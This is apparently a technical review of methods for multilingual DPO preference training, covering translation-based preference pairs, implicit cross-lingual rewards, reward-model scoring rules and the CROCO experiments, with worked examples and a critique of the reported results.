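Every chosen answer in a target language is a translation, and every rejected answer is the model's direct reply. Any recognisable trace of translation therefore predicts the label in 100% of pairs, while quality predicts it in 57% to 79%. A model trained on these pairs may learn translationese, but this is an inference that needs testing.

The DPO loss shows how strong the incentive could be. Imagine a policy that can respond to only one feature, and that the feature favours the chosen answer in a share $p$ of the pairs. The lowest average loss it can reach is

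$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Training starts at a loss of 0.69. If GPT-4's verdicts are right and there are no ties, the limits are as follows:

| Feature | Share of labels it predicts | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, Spanish | 57% | 0.68 |
| Quality, German | 70% | 0.61 |
| Quality, Japanese | 79% | 0.51 |
| Any trace of translation | 100% | 0 |

A policy that learned only which Spanish answers are better could barely reduce the loss. At the start of training, the average push towards a feature is proportional to $2p-1$, which is 0.14 for quality in Spanish and 1 for traces of translation. The push towards traces of translation is therefore about seven times as strong, assuming the model can change both features equally easily.

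In the English pairs, the chosen answers are originals and the rejected ones are translations, the reverse of the German pairs. This may not cancel the effect, because translations carry traces of their source language and a model could fit both kinds of pair by preferring text that began in English. A model that learned this rule would keep its English natural and make its German more like English.

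Answers written in English and then translated may be better organised or more complete than the model's direct German answers. These features are worth learning, and they also predict the label well. The model's direct German may also be so influenced by English already that translation adds few new traces. The harm from the confound depends on how easily the model can distinguish translated German from its direct German.

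Yang and colleagues also consider whether a model trained on translations could do well on benchmarks simply because the benchmarks are translated too. They reply that the model's own translations are fluent and differ from the machine translations in the benchmarks. This defence of the benchmark results is reasonable but incomplete, because two systems that translate from English can leave some of the same traces in their output. A higher win rate also does not show that German readers find the answers natural.

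In the closest test, by Samuel and colleagues in Norwegian, native speakers preferred the on-policy model to the one trained on translations in 67.5% of comparisons. The translations came from Tower-Plus-72B, a strong open translation model, so translator quality did not prevent the damage. In further experiments, even small quantities of translated answers reduced fluency. These results concern supervised training rather than DPO, but the likelihood term is supervised training on the chosen answer.

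Automatic judges may not detect the problem. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had judge models choose between human-written text and a version that had gone through machine translation. They used 200 items in each of 30 languages and showed each pair in both orders. GPT-4o's bias towards the machine version was slight in high-resource languages and much stronger in low-resource ones. A bias like this could inflate the pair accuracy and win rates of a method that trains on translations, especially in a language like Swahili.

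In a direct test, native speakers would compare answers from before and after training for naturalness alone, leaving out answers in the wrong language. Developers can also reduce the confound by translating the rejected answer into English and back, so that both answers have been translated. Double translation can introduce errors, so a native speaker should check a sample first.

### Why the signal fades

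The method can improve a language only while the translated English answers are better than the direct ones. In Russian, the translations averaged 7.75 and the direct answers 2.21, which left a lot of room for improvement. As the direct answers approach the quality of the translations, the labels become less reliable. If the direct answers become better than the translations, most labels will be wrong. Better English answers raise the limit on how much the method can improve a language, but only to the extent that translation preserves their added quality.

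Pair accuracy changed as this account predicts. German and Russian started at 70% and 74%, then drifted down to 60% or below after the first round. Italian had no training pairs, and its accuracy rose as the model's English improved, presumably because the translated answers improved faster than the direct ones.

CM-Align drops mathematics questions with nothing to rank, but Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding produces a pair from every prompt, even when the answers are similar in quality. Training loss doesn't show when this happens, because traces of translation still predict every label. A developer should measure pair accuracy again before each round and stop if it is close to 50%.

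In the major languages, current models' answers are much closer in quality to their English answers than Llama 3's were, so the method probably has little left to improve in Spanish or French.

### Low-resource languages and outside translators

Yang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Bengali, Swahili and Thai, and compared the model's own translations with those from Google Translate. GPT-4o judged the results, so these win rates are not comparable with the GPT-4 win rates above.

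| Language | Untrained | Two rounds, own translations | Two rounds, Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 2.79% | 28.07% | 29.10% |
| Bengali | 1.05% | 4.49% | 5.99% |
| Swahili | 1.01% | 2.07% | 3.45% |
| English | 35.12% | 39.27% | 38.38% |

Thai had already reached 23.3% after the first round. This fast rise suggests that the model could write reasonable Thai but often failed to when it answered directly, much as in Japanese. The gain in Swahili is eight to nine extra wins in 805 comparisons.

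The method therefore suits languages that a model translates into well but answers in badly, such as Thai. It does not suit Spanish, where the model's direct answers are already good, or Swahili, where its translations are probably poor.

An outside translator helps if it writes the target language better than the model does. Google Translate improved the results in all three languages by 1.0 to 1.5 points but slightly lowered the English result. Yang and colleagues suggest that outside translations harm the model's English because they differ from the text it normally generates. A developer could use the outside translator only for translations out of English and let the model translate into English itself, though this combination is untested.

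Before paying for an outside translator, it is worth having a native speaker compare about 50 of its translations with the model's own. Better translations cannot make up for a model that barely knows the language. Even with Google Translate, the model won only 3.45% of its Swahili comparisons. Yang and colleagues note that this kind of training cannot fully overcome gaps in the pretraining data.

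## Using an English-trained model's implicit reward to rank answers

A model trained with DPO on English pairs can rank answers in other languages without a separate reward model or judge. It scores each answer by its implicit reward, the scaled log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained model and its frozen reference assign to the answer. Yang and colleagues (2025) call this Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding. Unlike their 2024 method, it compares only answers the model wrote directly, so the chosen and rejected answers no longer differ in traces of translation.

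### Scoring a Spanish answer under an English prompt

Call the model trained on English pairs $\pi_0$ and its reference model $\pi_I$. The score of a Spanish answer $y$ is

$$s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_0(y\mid p, x_e) - \log \pi_I(y\mid p, x_e)\big] - \alpha|y|$$

Here $x_e$ is the English version of the prompt, and $p$ is an added instruction to reply only in Spanish unless the prompt asks for another language. The last term penalizes the answer's length $|y|$. The formula for English answers is the same but omits $p$.

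The model learned its preferences from English prompts, so scoring with an English prompt stays closer to its training data. Scoring also takes little compute, because each answer needs only one pass through each model and neither model generates text.

Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. Answer A is short and accurate, while answer B gives the same advice twice. The numbers are invented, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$.

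| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 60 | 120 |
| Log-probability, DPO-trained model | −70 | −150 |
| Log-probability, reference model | −82 | −165 |
| Implicit reward | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Length penalty | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Score | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Without the penalty, B would rank first, even though English DPO raised A's log-probability more per token (0.2 against 0.125). The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so many small increases can give a long answer a high reward. With any $\alpha$ above 0.005, A ranks first.

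Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ separately for each language, using the value that makes the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers as close as possible. A developer who has stored the log-ratios can try many values of $\alpha$ without running either model again.

### From prompts to a second round

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-SFT-DPO, an open model fine-tuned on general conversations and then trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. One round has five steps:

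1. Take 3,000 random UltraFeedback prompts and translate them into Spanish, Russian, German and French with Google Translate.
2. Sample ten answers to each prompt in each of the five languages, at a temperature of 0.9 so that they vary.
3. Score every answer under the English prompt.
4. Label the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
5. Train for one pass with DPO plus the likelihood term, at $\beta = 0.1$.

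This produces 150,000 answers and 15,000 pairs. In the second round, the newly trained model generates new answers and replaces $\pi_0$ in the score. The score still uses the original $\pi_I$ as its reference, whereas the DPO loss uses the latest model. The two references are easy to confuse when writing the code.

Training a model on English answers ranked by its own scores mostly makes it more likely to give answers it already scores highly. For Spanish, the scores are computed with an English prompt, but the training pair contains the Spanish prompt, so training can transfer the model's preferences from English to Spanish.

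The prompts came from the same collection as those used in the model's English preference training, so the scores may be more reliable on them than on unfamiliar prompts. Anyone using prompts from another source should check a sample of the pairs first.

### Three ways to score the same answer

Yang and colleagues also tried two simpler scores. One uses the target-language prompt instead of the English one. The other has the model translate the answer into English and scores the translation under the English prompt. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on X-AlpacaEval after one round with each score, along with averages calculated from the five languages.

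| Scoring method | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.2% | 11.3% | 11.1% | 10.2% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Translated answer, English prompt | 18.4% | 8.7% | 7.4% | 6.1% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| Original answer, target-language prompt | 19.9% | 12.6% | 11.5% | 10.1% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Original answer, English prompt | 20.5% | 14.5% | 16.0% | 14.5% | 17.1% | 16.5% |

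The three scores are identical for English answers, so the spread in English, from 18.4% to 20.5%, must come from chance or from the pairs in other languages. A gap of two points in another language therefore means little. The English prompt's lead of more than four points in Russian and German is more convincing.

With the target-language prompt, German's win rate rose from 11.9% to 17.3%, but it did not improve after correcting for length. Yang and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the model's initial ability in each language. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Spanish and French started almost level, yet French gained 4.1 points and Spanish gained 1.3.

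The comparison also changes two things at once, because the best-scoring setup uses an English prompt and adds an explicit instruction about the language. Testing the Spanish prompt with the same instruction in front of it would show how much each change contributes.

The poor results for translated answers may be specific to this model. Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorts the answers, and they describe the model as far worse at translation than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A good outside translator might do better. Translation also leaves an English reply to a Spanish prompt unchanged, and this version of the score includes no instruction about language that would lower the reply's score.

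Even with the instruction, an answer in the wrong language does not always score low. Both models receive the instruction in their prompt, so if it lowers the probability of an English reply by the same factor in each, the effect cancels in the ratio. A language detector should remove replies in the wrong language before scoring.

### How accurate the pairs are

GPT-4o checked 100 pairs per language from the first scoring method, which uses the English prompt and the original answer. It agreed with the method's ranking for 71% of pairs in English, 69% in French, 67% in German, 62% in Russian and 61% in Spanish. In samples this small, the differences between languages could be due to chance. The average of 66% over all 500 pairs is clearly above the 50% expected from random ranking.

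About a third of the labels were therefore either wrong or given to pairs that GPT-4o judged a tie. Each pair contains the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten answers, which should be the easiest to rank. Labels would probably be less accurate for answers with closer scores.

### Why the win rate rose twice as much as the corrected one

Over two rounds, the average win rate rose by 12.72 points, or by 5.97 after correcting for length.

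| Language | Length-corrected: start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Plain: start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.2% | 20.5% | 21.2% | 17.4% | 26.4% | 31.4% |
| Spanish | 11.3% | 14.5% | 16.9% | 12.4% | 19.5% | 23.4% |
| Russian | 11.1% | 16.0% | 18.1% | 13.8% | 22.5% | 25.8% |
| German | 10.2% | 14.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% | 19.7% | 26.3% |
| French | 11.6% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 13.1% | 21.2% | 25.4% |
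| Average | 12.27% | 16.52% | 18.24% | 13.71% | 21.86% | 26.43% |

The gap arises because automatic judges tend to prefer longer answers, and the average answer grew from 1,695 to 2,255 characters over the two rounds. The corrected figure comes from a regression that separates the effects of length and quality. Some extra text is useful, so the correction may remove part of a real improvement, but 5.97 points is the safer estimate.

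English DPO had already nearly doubled the average answer length, from 898 characters to 1,695. The implicit reward measures what that training changed, so it is likely to favour longer answers too. The length penalty slowed this growth but didn't stop it. Length also accounted for more of the gain in the second round than in the first. The plain win rate rose by 4.6 points in the second round, while the length-corrected rate rose by only 1.7. The corrected rate didn't change in French.

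The answers also improved on a multilingual version of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. The average score GPT-4o gave them rose from 6.20 to 6.66 and then 6.77 out of 10. Scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks changed by less than 0.3 points, so the training did not noticeably harm the model's knowledge.

The final model also beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct on average (18.2% against 13.7%, length-corrected), even though Meta trained that model on a large amount of annotated preference data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better in English and Spanish, but its average was lower because of its low scores in Russian, German and French.

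Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding reached only 13.9% from the same starting model, in the better of two rounds. But the test was hard for this method because the starting model translates poorly and its answers were already fairly close in quality across languages. In the CROCO tests, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding scored below EuroLLM-9B, but Zhang and colleagues did not retrain the two from a common base.

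### Results in Bengali, Swahili and Thai

A separate experiment trained the same starting model in English and three languages in which Llama 3 is weaker. The table gives win rates before training and after two rounds.

| Language | Length-corrected | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| English | 17.2% → 17.7% | 17.4% → 32.1% |
| Thai | 10.3% → 23.2% | 14.2% → 29.6% |
| Bengali | 3.0% → 7.9% | 4.4% → 14.1% |
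| Swahili | 2.6% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 6.3% |

Thai improved most, as it did with the 2024 method. Swahili gained 0.6 points after the length correction, equivalent to about five more wins in 805 comparisons. The Swahili result doesn't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the method gives a strong signal for any language.

In English, the corrected win rate rose to 22.0% after the first round and fell to 17.7% after the second, while the uncorrected win rate kept rising. A developer who tracked only the uncorrected rate would have kept the worse model. Yang and colleagues suggest that the length preferences in the other languages' pairs spread to English.

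### What makes the scores noisy

The English prompt leaves out some of what the user said. A French user who writes *tu* may expect a familiar tone, but the English prompt has only "you", so the score can't reflect whether an answer's tone matches. A mistranslated prompt can do more damage. If a translator turns "How can I improve my pitch?" into a Spanish question about singing, the model may answer it well, but the score will be based on the English question, which might be about sales.

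The preferences also come from English. According to *CAPO*, cross-lingual methods often carry over biases from the source language. If English training led the model to score informal emails higher, it will probably score them higher in Japanese too.

Implicit rewards can also generalise poorly. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that they depend more on an answer's particular words than explicit reward models do, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. In a small controlled test, both kinds of model learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly.

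In a more realistic test, both kinds of model were trained on UltraFeedback and then ranked answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, a task close to cross-lingual scoring. Both kinds lost some accuracy, but the explicit models were usually more accurate. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had already found implicit rewards weaker on unfamiliar prompts and on answers from different models.

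English and Spanish answers share few words besides numbers, but both use headings and bullet points. Cross-lingual scores may therefore depend too much on formatting. A quick check is to compare how often chosen and rejected answers contain lists.

In a language they handle poorly, the DPO-trained model and its reference model both assign low probabilities to nearly every answer. The ranking can still be accurate, because the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99% of test pairs correctly, even though the model could not produce a single correct route.

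The greater risk is random noise in the log-ratio. Suppose the better of two Swahili answers should have a log-ratio 5 higher than the other's, and each answer has 200 tokens. If each token's log-ratio has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the worse answer ranks first about 11% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the worse answer ranks first about 31% of the time.

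### How errors grow from round to round

In the second round, the model that ranks the answers has already learned from its own labels. Call this model $\pi_1$. Its log-ratio has two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_I(y)} = \log\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_I(y)}$$

The first part contains whatever round one added, including its mistakes, and the second contains the English preferences. Take two French answers about repotting basil, one in plain paragraphs and a worse one in bullet points. English DPO gave them log-ratios of 12 and 10, so the plain answer ranks first. If mislabelled pairs in round one raised the bulleted answer's log-probability by 4, its log-ratio becomes 14, so it ranks first instead and the second round trains the model to use even more bullet points.

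*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a purer case of this feedback, in which an answer's reward is just its log-probability under the current model. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. With $\beta = 1$, the formula for the best policy squares these probabilities and rescales them. The first answer's probability rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two, without any new evidence that it is better.

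Keeping the original $\pi_I$ as the scoring reference limits this problem. In the second round, it gave a length-corrected win rate of 18.2%, against 16.7% with a more recent model as the reference, and the answers were 5% shorter. The more recent reference was presumably $\pi_0$. The paper calls it the round-one model, but that is also the model being compared with the reference, so their ratio would always be 1.

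If so, the alternative score kept only what round one had added. In the basil example, a mistaken rise of 1 would be enough to put the bulleted answer first, because it would score 1 and the plain answer 0. With $\pi_I$ as the reference, the plain answer still wins, 12 to 11.

A stricter option is to score every round with $\pi_0$ and $\pi_I$, so that no labels depend on earlier ones. The study did not test this, and the scores might become less accurate as the new model's answers diverge from those of $\pi_0$.

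### Both models must be available

The method needs the DPO-trained model and the exact reference model used to train it. Many companies release only the final model or don't say which steps produced it. Yang and colleagues chose Llama-3-8B-SFT-DPO because both models and the training data are public.

The nearest available model is a poor substitute for the original reference model. If the developer uses the raw pretrained model as the reference, the log-ratio also reflects everything the model learned in supervised fine-tuning, so an answer could score highly just for sounding like a chatbot. The scoring code should also use the same tokenizer and chat format for both models, because a difference in either can affect the score more than the learned preferences do.

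A developer without a matching pair of models can create one by saving a copy of an instruction-tuned model and then training the model with DPO on UltraFeedback. Related training methods also work, such as KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad and produces models with the same kind of implicit reward. Yang and colleagues started from a KTO-trained model, used KTO in both rounds, and raised the average win rate by 4.3 points, or 3.2 after correcting for length.

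### Asking the model to judge its own answers

A developer can also show the model two of its own Spanish answers and ask which is better. This needs no reference model and no earlier DPO. It lets the developer set the criteria, for example by asking which answer sounds more natural or uses the right level of formality.

No published experiment seems to have had a model rank its own target-language answers this way and then train on the result. The indirect evidence is mixed. According to *mR3* (2025), prompted judges' performance in English does not carry over well to other languages. In the CROCO study, two recent judge models chose the right answer in 79% and 91% of pairs on a multilingual benchmark. Both have at least 24 billion parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter model judging its own Swahili may do much worse.

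A developer who has the English pairs may get better results by training the judge on them instead of relying on a prompt alone. Razin and colleagues also tested models trained to judge whether an answer is good, with the probability of "Yes" as the score, and found them about as robust to changes in wording as other explicit reward models.

Self-judging has the same feedback problem as the implicit reward. A model that often writes *am Ende des Tages* in German is unlikely to penalize the phrase when judging answers, and training on its judgments will make the phrase more common.

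To choose between the two methods, a developer can have native speakers pick the better of the model's two answers in a few hundred pairs and see which method agrees with them more often. The developer should give the self-judge each pair in both orders, since a prompted model may favour the first answer. They could also try giving it the English version of the question with the untranslated answers, the combination that worked best for the implicit reward.

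## Scoring sampled answers with a reward model or a judge

A model that ranks its own answers passes its mistakes on from one round to the next. A separate reward model or judge makes mistakes too, but they stay the same while the policy changes. Using one takes four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each target-language prompt from the model in training.
2. Remove off-language answers and answers that are cut off.
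3. Score each remaining answer.
4. Label a high-scoring answer as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected.

As with the implicit reward, chosen and rejected answers don't systematically differ in authorship or traces of translation, but they can differ in ways that reflect the scorer's biases. The developer also has to decide how many answers to sample and which of the low-scoring ones to reject.

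### CROCO's rule for choosing a pair

Zhang and colleagues tested this procedure in CROCO. They translated 20,000 English instructions, mostly about coding, reasoning, chat and mathematics, into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B each generated 64 answers to every prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored them. The reward model's preference training data was only in English, but its base model, Qwen3-8B, is multilingual.

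The chosen answer is the one with the highest score. The rejected answer is the one whose score lies nearest to two standard deviations below the mean:

$$y_w = \arg\max_y R(x,y), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_y \big|R(x,y)-(\mu_x-2\sigma_x)\big|$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for prompt $x$. The rule comes from *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), a study on English data that found answers chosen this way more useful than the lowest-scoring ones. The lowest-scoring of 64 answers may be one sentence repeated forty times, which the policy would rarely write anyway.

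This example applies the rule to eight invented scores for answers to a Danish question about descaling a kettle. In the second row, the last answer has collapsed into repeated text.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Target | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 12, 11, 11, 10, 9, 8, 5 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 14 | 5 |
| 14, 12, 11, 11, 10, 9, 8, −11 | 8.0 | 7.4 | −6.8 | 14 | −11 |

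The rule picks the lowest score in both rows, although it was supposed to avoid it in the second. The broken answer lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation so much that the target drops too.

With any eight scores, the rule picks the lowest. If the lowest lies $2+a$ standard deviations below the mean, the second-lowest can be nearer the target of two standard deviations below only if it lies more than $2-a$ below the mean. The squares of these two distances would then add up to more than $8+2a^2$, but the squared distances of all eight scores, measured in standard deviations, add up to exactly 8. The other scores must also balance the two low ones around the mean, so the rule can differ from taking the lowest only with eleven answers or more.

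With 64 answers, the rule can reject an answer other than the lowest-scoring one. Suppose 63 ordinary answers have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the lowest of them scores 5.4, and one broken answer scores −10. The target is then 3.3, so the rule rejects the answer that scored 5.4 rather than the broken one. If the scores follow a bell curve without such outliers, usually only one or two of the 64 fall below the target, and the rejected answer is typically the lowest or second-lowest.

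A developer who samples four or eight answers can therefore skip the formula, use the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one, and catch broken answers with a separate check for repetition. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their rule with taking the lowest-scoring answer, so the case for the rule in other languages still depends on the English study.

### How well English-trained reward models rank other languages

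Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* that *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) had already used reward models across languages, but only on simple tasks and with an older type of model. In their own experiment, they tested whether it helps to translate the preference data first. They translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, trained a reward model on the translated pairs for each language, and compared it with one trained on the English originals.

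The table shows accuracy on a translated version of RewardBench for reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The first number in each cell is for the model trained on translated pairs, and the second is for the model trained on English pairs.

| Test language | Overall | Ordinary chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% / 79.3% | 79.1% / 86.3% | 65.5% / 72.4% |
| Italian | 73.0% / 79.0% | 75.4% / 83.0% | 65.7% / 75.1% |
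| Korean | 67.3% / 71.6% | 69.6% / 69.8% | 60.1% / 73.0% |
| Chinese | 65.6% / 70.2% | 68.7% / 54.7% | 52.6% / 79.3% |

The English-trained model scored best overall in all four languages, and it led again with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the base, by 2.6 to 4.3 points. In Chinese, however, its lead came mostly from reasoning, a category that includes program code. On ordinary Chinese chat it was right only 54.7% of the time, which is close to guessing. With Qwen as the base, it scored 58.7% on Chinese chat, against 69.8% after training on translations. A developer who wants better Chinese conversation should therefore check the chat score as well as the average.

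Hong and colleagues attribute the transfer to how little English training changes the base model. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages, stacked the five resulting vectors into a matrix, and measured the largest singular value's share of the total. The share is 1 if all five vectors point the same way and 0.2 if they are equally long and at right angles. English training kept this share closest to the base model's, while Korean training made the languages' vectors most alike. This fits the accuracy figures, but it is a correlation across a handful of models. Translation errors in the non-English pairs could also explain part of the gap.

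They then used both kinds of reward model to build DPO pairs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated four answers to each of 10,000 translated UltraFeedback prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. The English-trained reward model led to higher win rates in Spanish, Italian and Korean and tied in Chinese. The largest gain over the original model was 9.3 points, in Spanish. Translating an English preference set just to train a reward model therefore seems not to be worth the effort. The study did not train a reward model on native speakers' preferences.

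Newer scorers are considerably more accurate. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on M-RewardBench, Gureja and colleagues' translated benchmark, and compared the results with the older published figures. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Language | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a judge | GPT-4 Turbo as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90.2% | 90.8% | 84.5% |
| French | 90.2% | 91.1% | 85.2% |
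| Italian | 91.0% | 91.3% | 84.2% |
| Dutch | 91.3% | 91.5% | 85.1% |
| Spanish | 90.9% | 91.5% | 84.7% |
| Portuguese | 90.6% | 91.3% | 83.9% |
| All 23 languages | 88.2% | 90.8% | 83.5% |
| The 17 others | 87.3% | 90.6% | 83.1% |

The reward model scores about three points lower outside these six languages, while the newer judge scores almost the same. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that processes each answer once is the practical choice for scoring a million answers in French or Dutch. A large judge model may be worth the extra cost for a few thousand answers in a language further from English.

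These accuracies probably overstate how well a scorer will do when building pairs, because 64 answers from one model to one question are often more alike than the two answers in a RewardBench pair. The benchmark answers are also translations, so the benchmark does little to test whether a scorer can detect unnatural phrasing.

### Why a ranking within one language can be enough

Suppose the reward model scores every Danish answer 3 points lower than an equally good French one. That doesn't matter for DPO as long as all the candidates are Danish, because their order stays the same.

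The same holds if the reward model also compresses the Danish scores. If the scores become $R' = aR + b$ with a positive $a$, the mean becomes $a\mu + b$, the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, and the target $\mu - 2\sigma$ changes in the same way as the scores. CROCO's rule therefore picks the same two answers. A fixed threshold, such as "keep only answers above 7", would correspond to a different cutoff on the original scores.

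The argument does not hold for an off-language answer, because its score carries another language's offset. If English scores run as high as the French ones, an English reply to a Danish prompt would start with a 3-point advantage. The language filter therefore comes before the scoring.

A scoring bias also harms the preference pairs when it favours some answers over others in the same language. If a reward model learned from English data to score numbered lists higher, a Danish answer with a list gets extra points that one without a list doesn't. Judges' bias towards translated text causes the same problem.

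Zhang and colleagues report that the average scores for EuroLLM-9B's answers differ by at most 0.9 points between languages, while scores within a language spread by about 6. This is limited evidence that the reward model ranks answers well in each language. A reward model that ranked Danish answers at random could produce the same averages, and much of the spread within a language may come from some prompts being harder than others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure ranking quality in each language.

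A fairly weak scorer can still produce accurate pairs if its errors are random. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error with the same variance. This scorer orders two random answers correctly 75% of the time. If each pair consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of four answers, about 10% of pairs are mislabelled. With CROCO's rule and 64 answers, about 0.2% are mislabelled.

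In practice, the scorer's errors are not independent. GPT-4o confirmed only 66% of the implicit reward's pairs, although each pair contained the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten answers. Sampling more answers also gives the scorer's biases more chances to affect which answers are chosen. In the invented example, half of the top answer's lead over the average is error rather than quality. If that error comes from a bias toward lists, lists will appear repeatedly among the chosen answers.

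### What CROCO gained over its base models

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on EuroEval, whose 32 datasets in the seven languages cover reading, knowledge, common sense and grammar. The table shows each model's change in points from its untrained version. "Fine-tuning" means supervised training on the translated reference answers, or on the original answers for English.

| Language | EuroLLM-9B: fine-tuning | DPO, one language | DPO, all seven | aya-3B: fine-tuning | DPO, one language | DPO, all seven |
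|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | −5.3 | +1.0 | +1.1 | −4.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| German | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.2 | −4.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| English | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −2.8 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Spanish | −2.9 | −1.3 | +0.9 | −1.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| French | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −5.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Italian | −7.6 | +3.6 | −1.3 | −10.7 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Dutch | −3.9 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −6.0 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

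DPO improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of the 14 settings, as the paper claims. For aya-3B, the paper claims 11 gains out of 14, but its table shows seven gains and seven losses. The text also calls French's 0.3-point drop the only meaningful one, although Spanish fell by 0.5. DPO raised aya-3B's average score on these tests by less than a tenth of a point.

Even some of EuroLLM-9B's larger changes come mostly from single datasets. In Italian, the gain of 3.6 comes almost entirely from MMLU, which rose from 52.6% to 62.0%. In Spanish, the loss of 1.3 comes from INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, which fell from 63.4% to 53.1%. It would be odd for a light round of DPO to add that much knowledge in Italian and remove that much in Spanish, so the way the tests were run may have contributed.

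The contrast with supervised training is much clearer. Fine-tuning on translated answers lowered aya-3B's scores by 1.4 to 10.7 points. Fine-tuning it on its own highest-scoring answers did no better, lowering them by 3.0 to 10.6 points, so translation can't be the only cause. Another may be the learning rate, which was 40 times higher for fine-tuning (0.0002) than for DPO (0.000005). Zhang and colleagues chose both rates by searching over settings, and the two loss functions don't need the same rate, but the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function.

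DPO made more difference to open-ended answers. The test was m-ArenaHard 2.1, which has 498 prompts per language for coding, creative writing and mathematics. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge, the seven-language version of EuroLLM-9B won between 53.8% (Danish) and 58.4% (Dutch) of comparisons with its base, after correcting for length. For aya-3B, the range was 55.5% (English) to 66.3% (Dutch). A second judge gave smaller margins. As with other methods, the training seems to have changed the models' way of answering much more than their knowledge.

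Even after DPO, EuroLLM-9B remained much weaker than Gemma 3 12B, a somewhat larger model. It won 10% to 17% of comparisons with Gemma before DPO, and training changed those win rates by −2.1 to +4.9 points.

The seven-language model improved slightly in languages for which it had no pairs, gaining 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish. In separate runs on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, EuroLLM-9B beat its base model on open-ended prompts in all four languages. All the languages in the study are European and use the Latin alphabet, so the study doesn't show whether CROCO works in languages such as Thai or Amharic.

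### What the other CROCO tests say

In the paper's numbers, translated prompts beat English ones in Dutch, German, French and Italian, four of the six languages compared. The paper's text lists Danish instead of Dutch, and the caption for the same comparison gives the count as five.

The count depends on a few unstable datasets. The table shows EuroLLM-9B's gain from DPO with each kind of prompt. The last two columns leave out the one dataset in each language whose score moved by about ten points, which was a word-sense test for Danish, INCLUDE for Spanish and MMLU for Italian.

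| Language | English prompts | Translated prompts | English, one dataset removed | Translated, one dataset removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.8 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| German | +0.9 | +1.0 | | |
| Spanish | +0.2 | −1.3 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| French | +0.2 | +0.6 | | |
| Italian | −0.7 | +3.6 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| Dutch | −0.1 | +0.2 | | |

Translated prompts win in four languages with these three tests included, and in all six without them. Removing data after seeing the results can't prove that translated prompts are better, but it shows that the count depends on those three tests.

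To test the effect of prompt language, Zhang and colleagues built the seven-language set in three versions, with the prompt in the language of the chosen answer, the language of the rejected answer, or a random one of the seven. This makes sense only if the two answers in a pair can be in different languages. They also count how often each language appears among the chosen and the rejected answers, and those counts would have to be equal if every pair kept to one language. So the seven-language run seems to have compared answers across languages, which ranking within a language is meant to avoid. The one-language runs are therefore a better test of the argument for ranking within a language.

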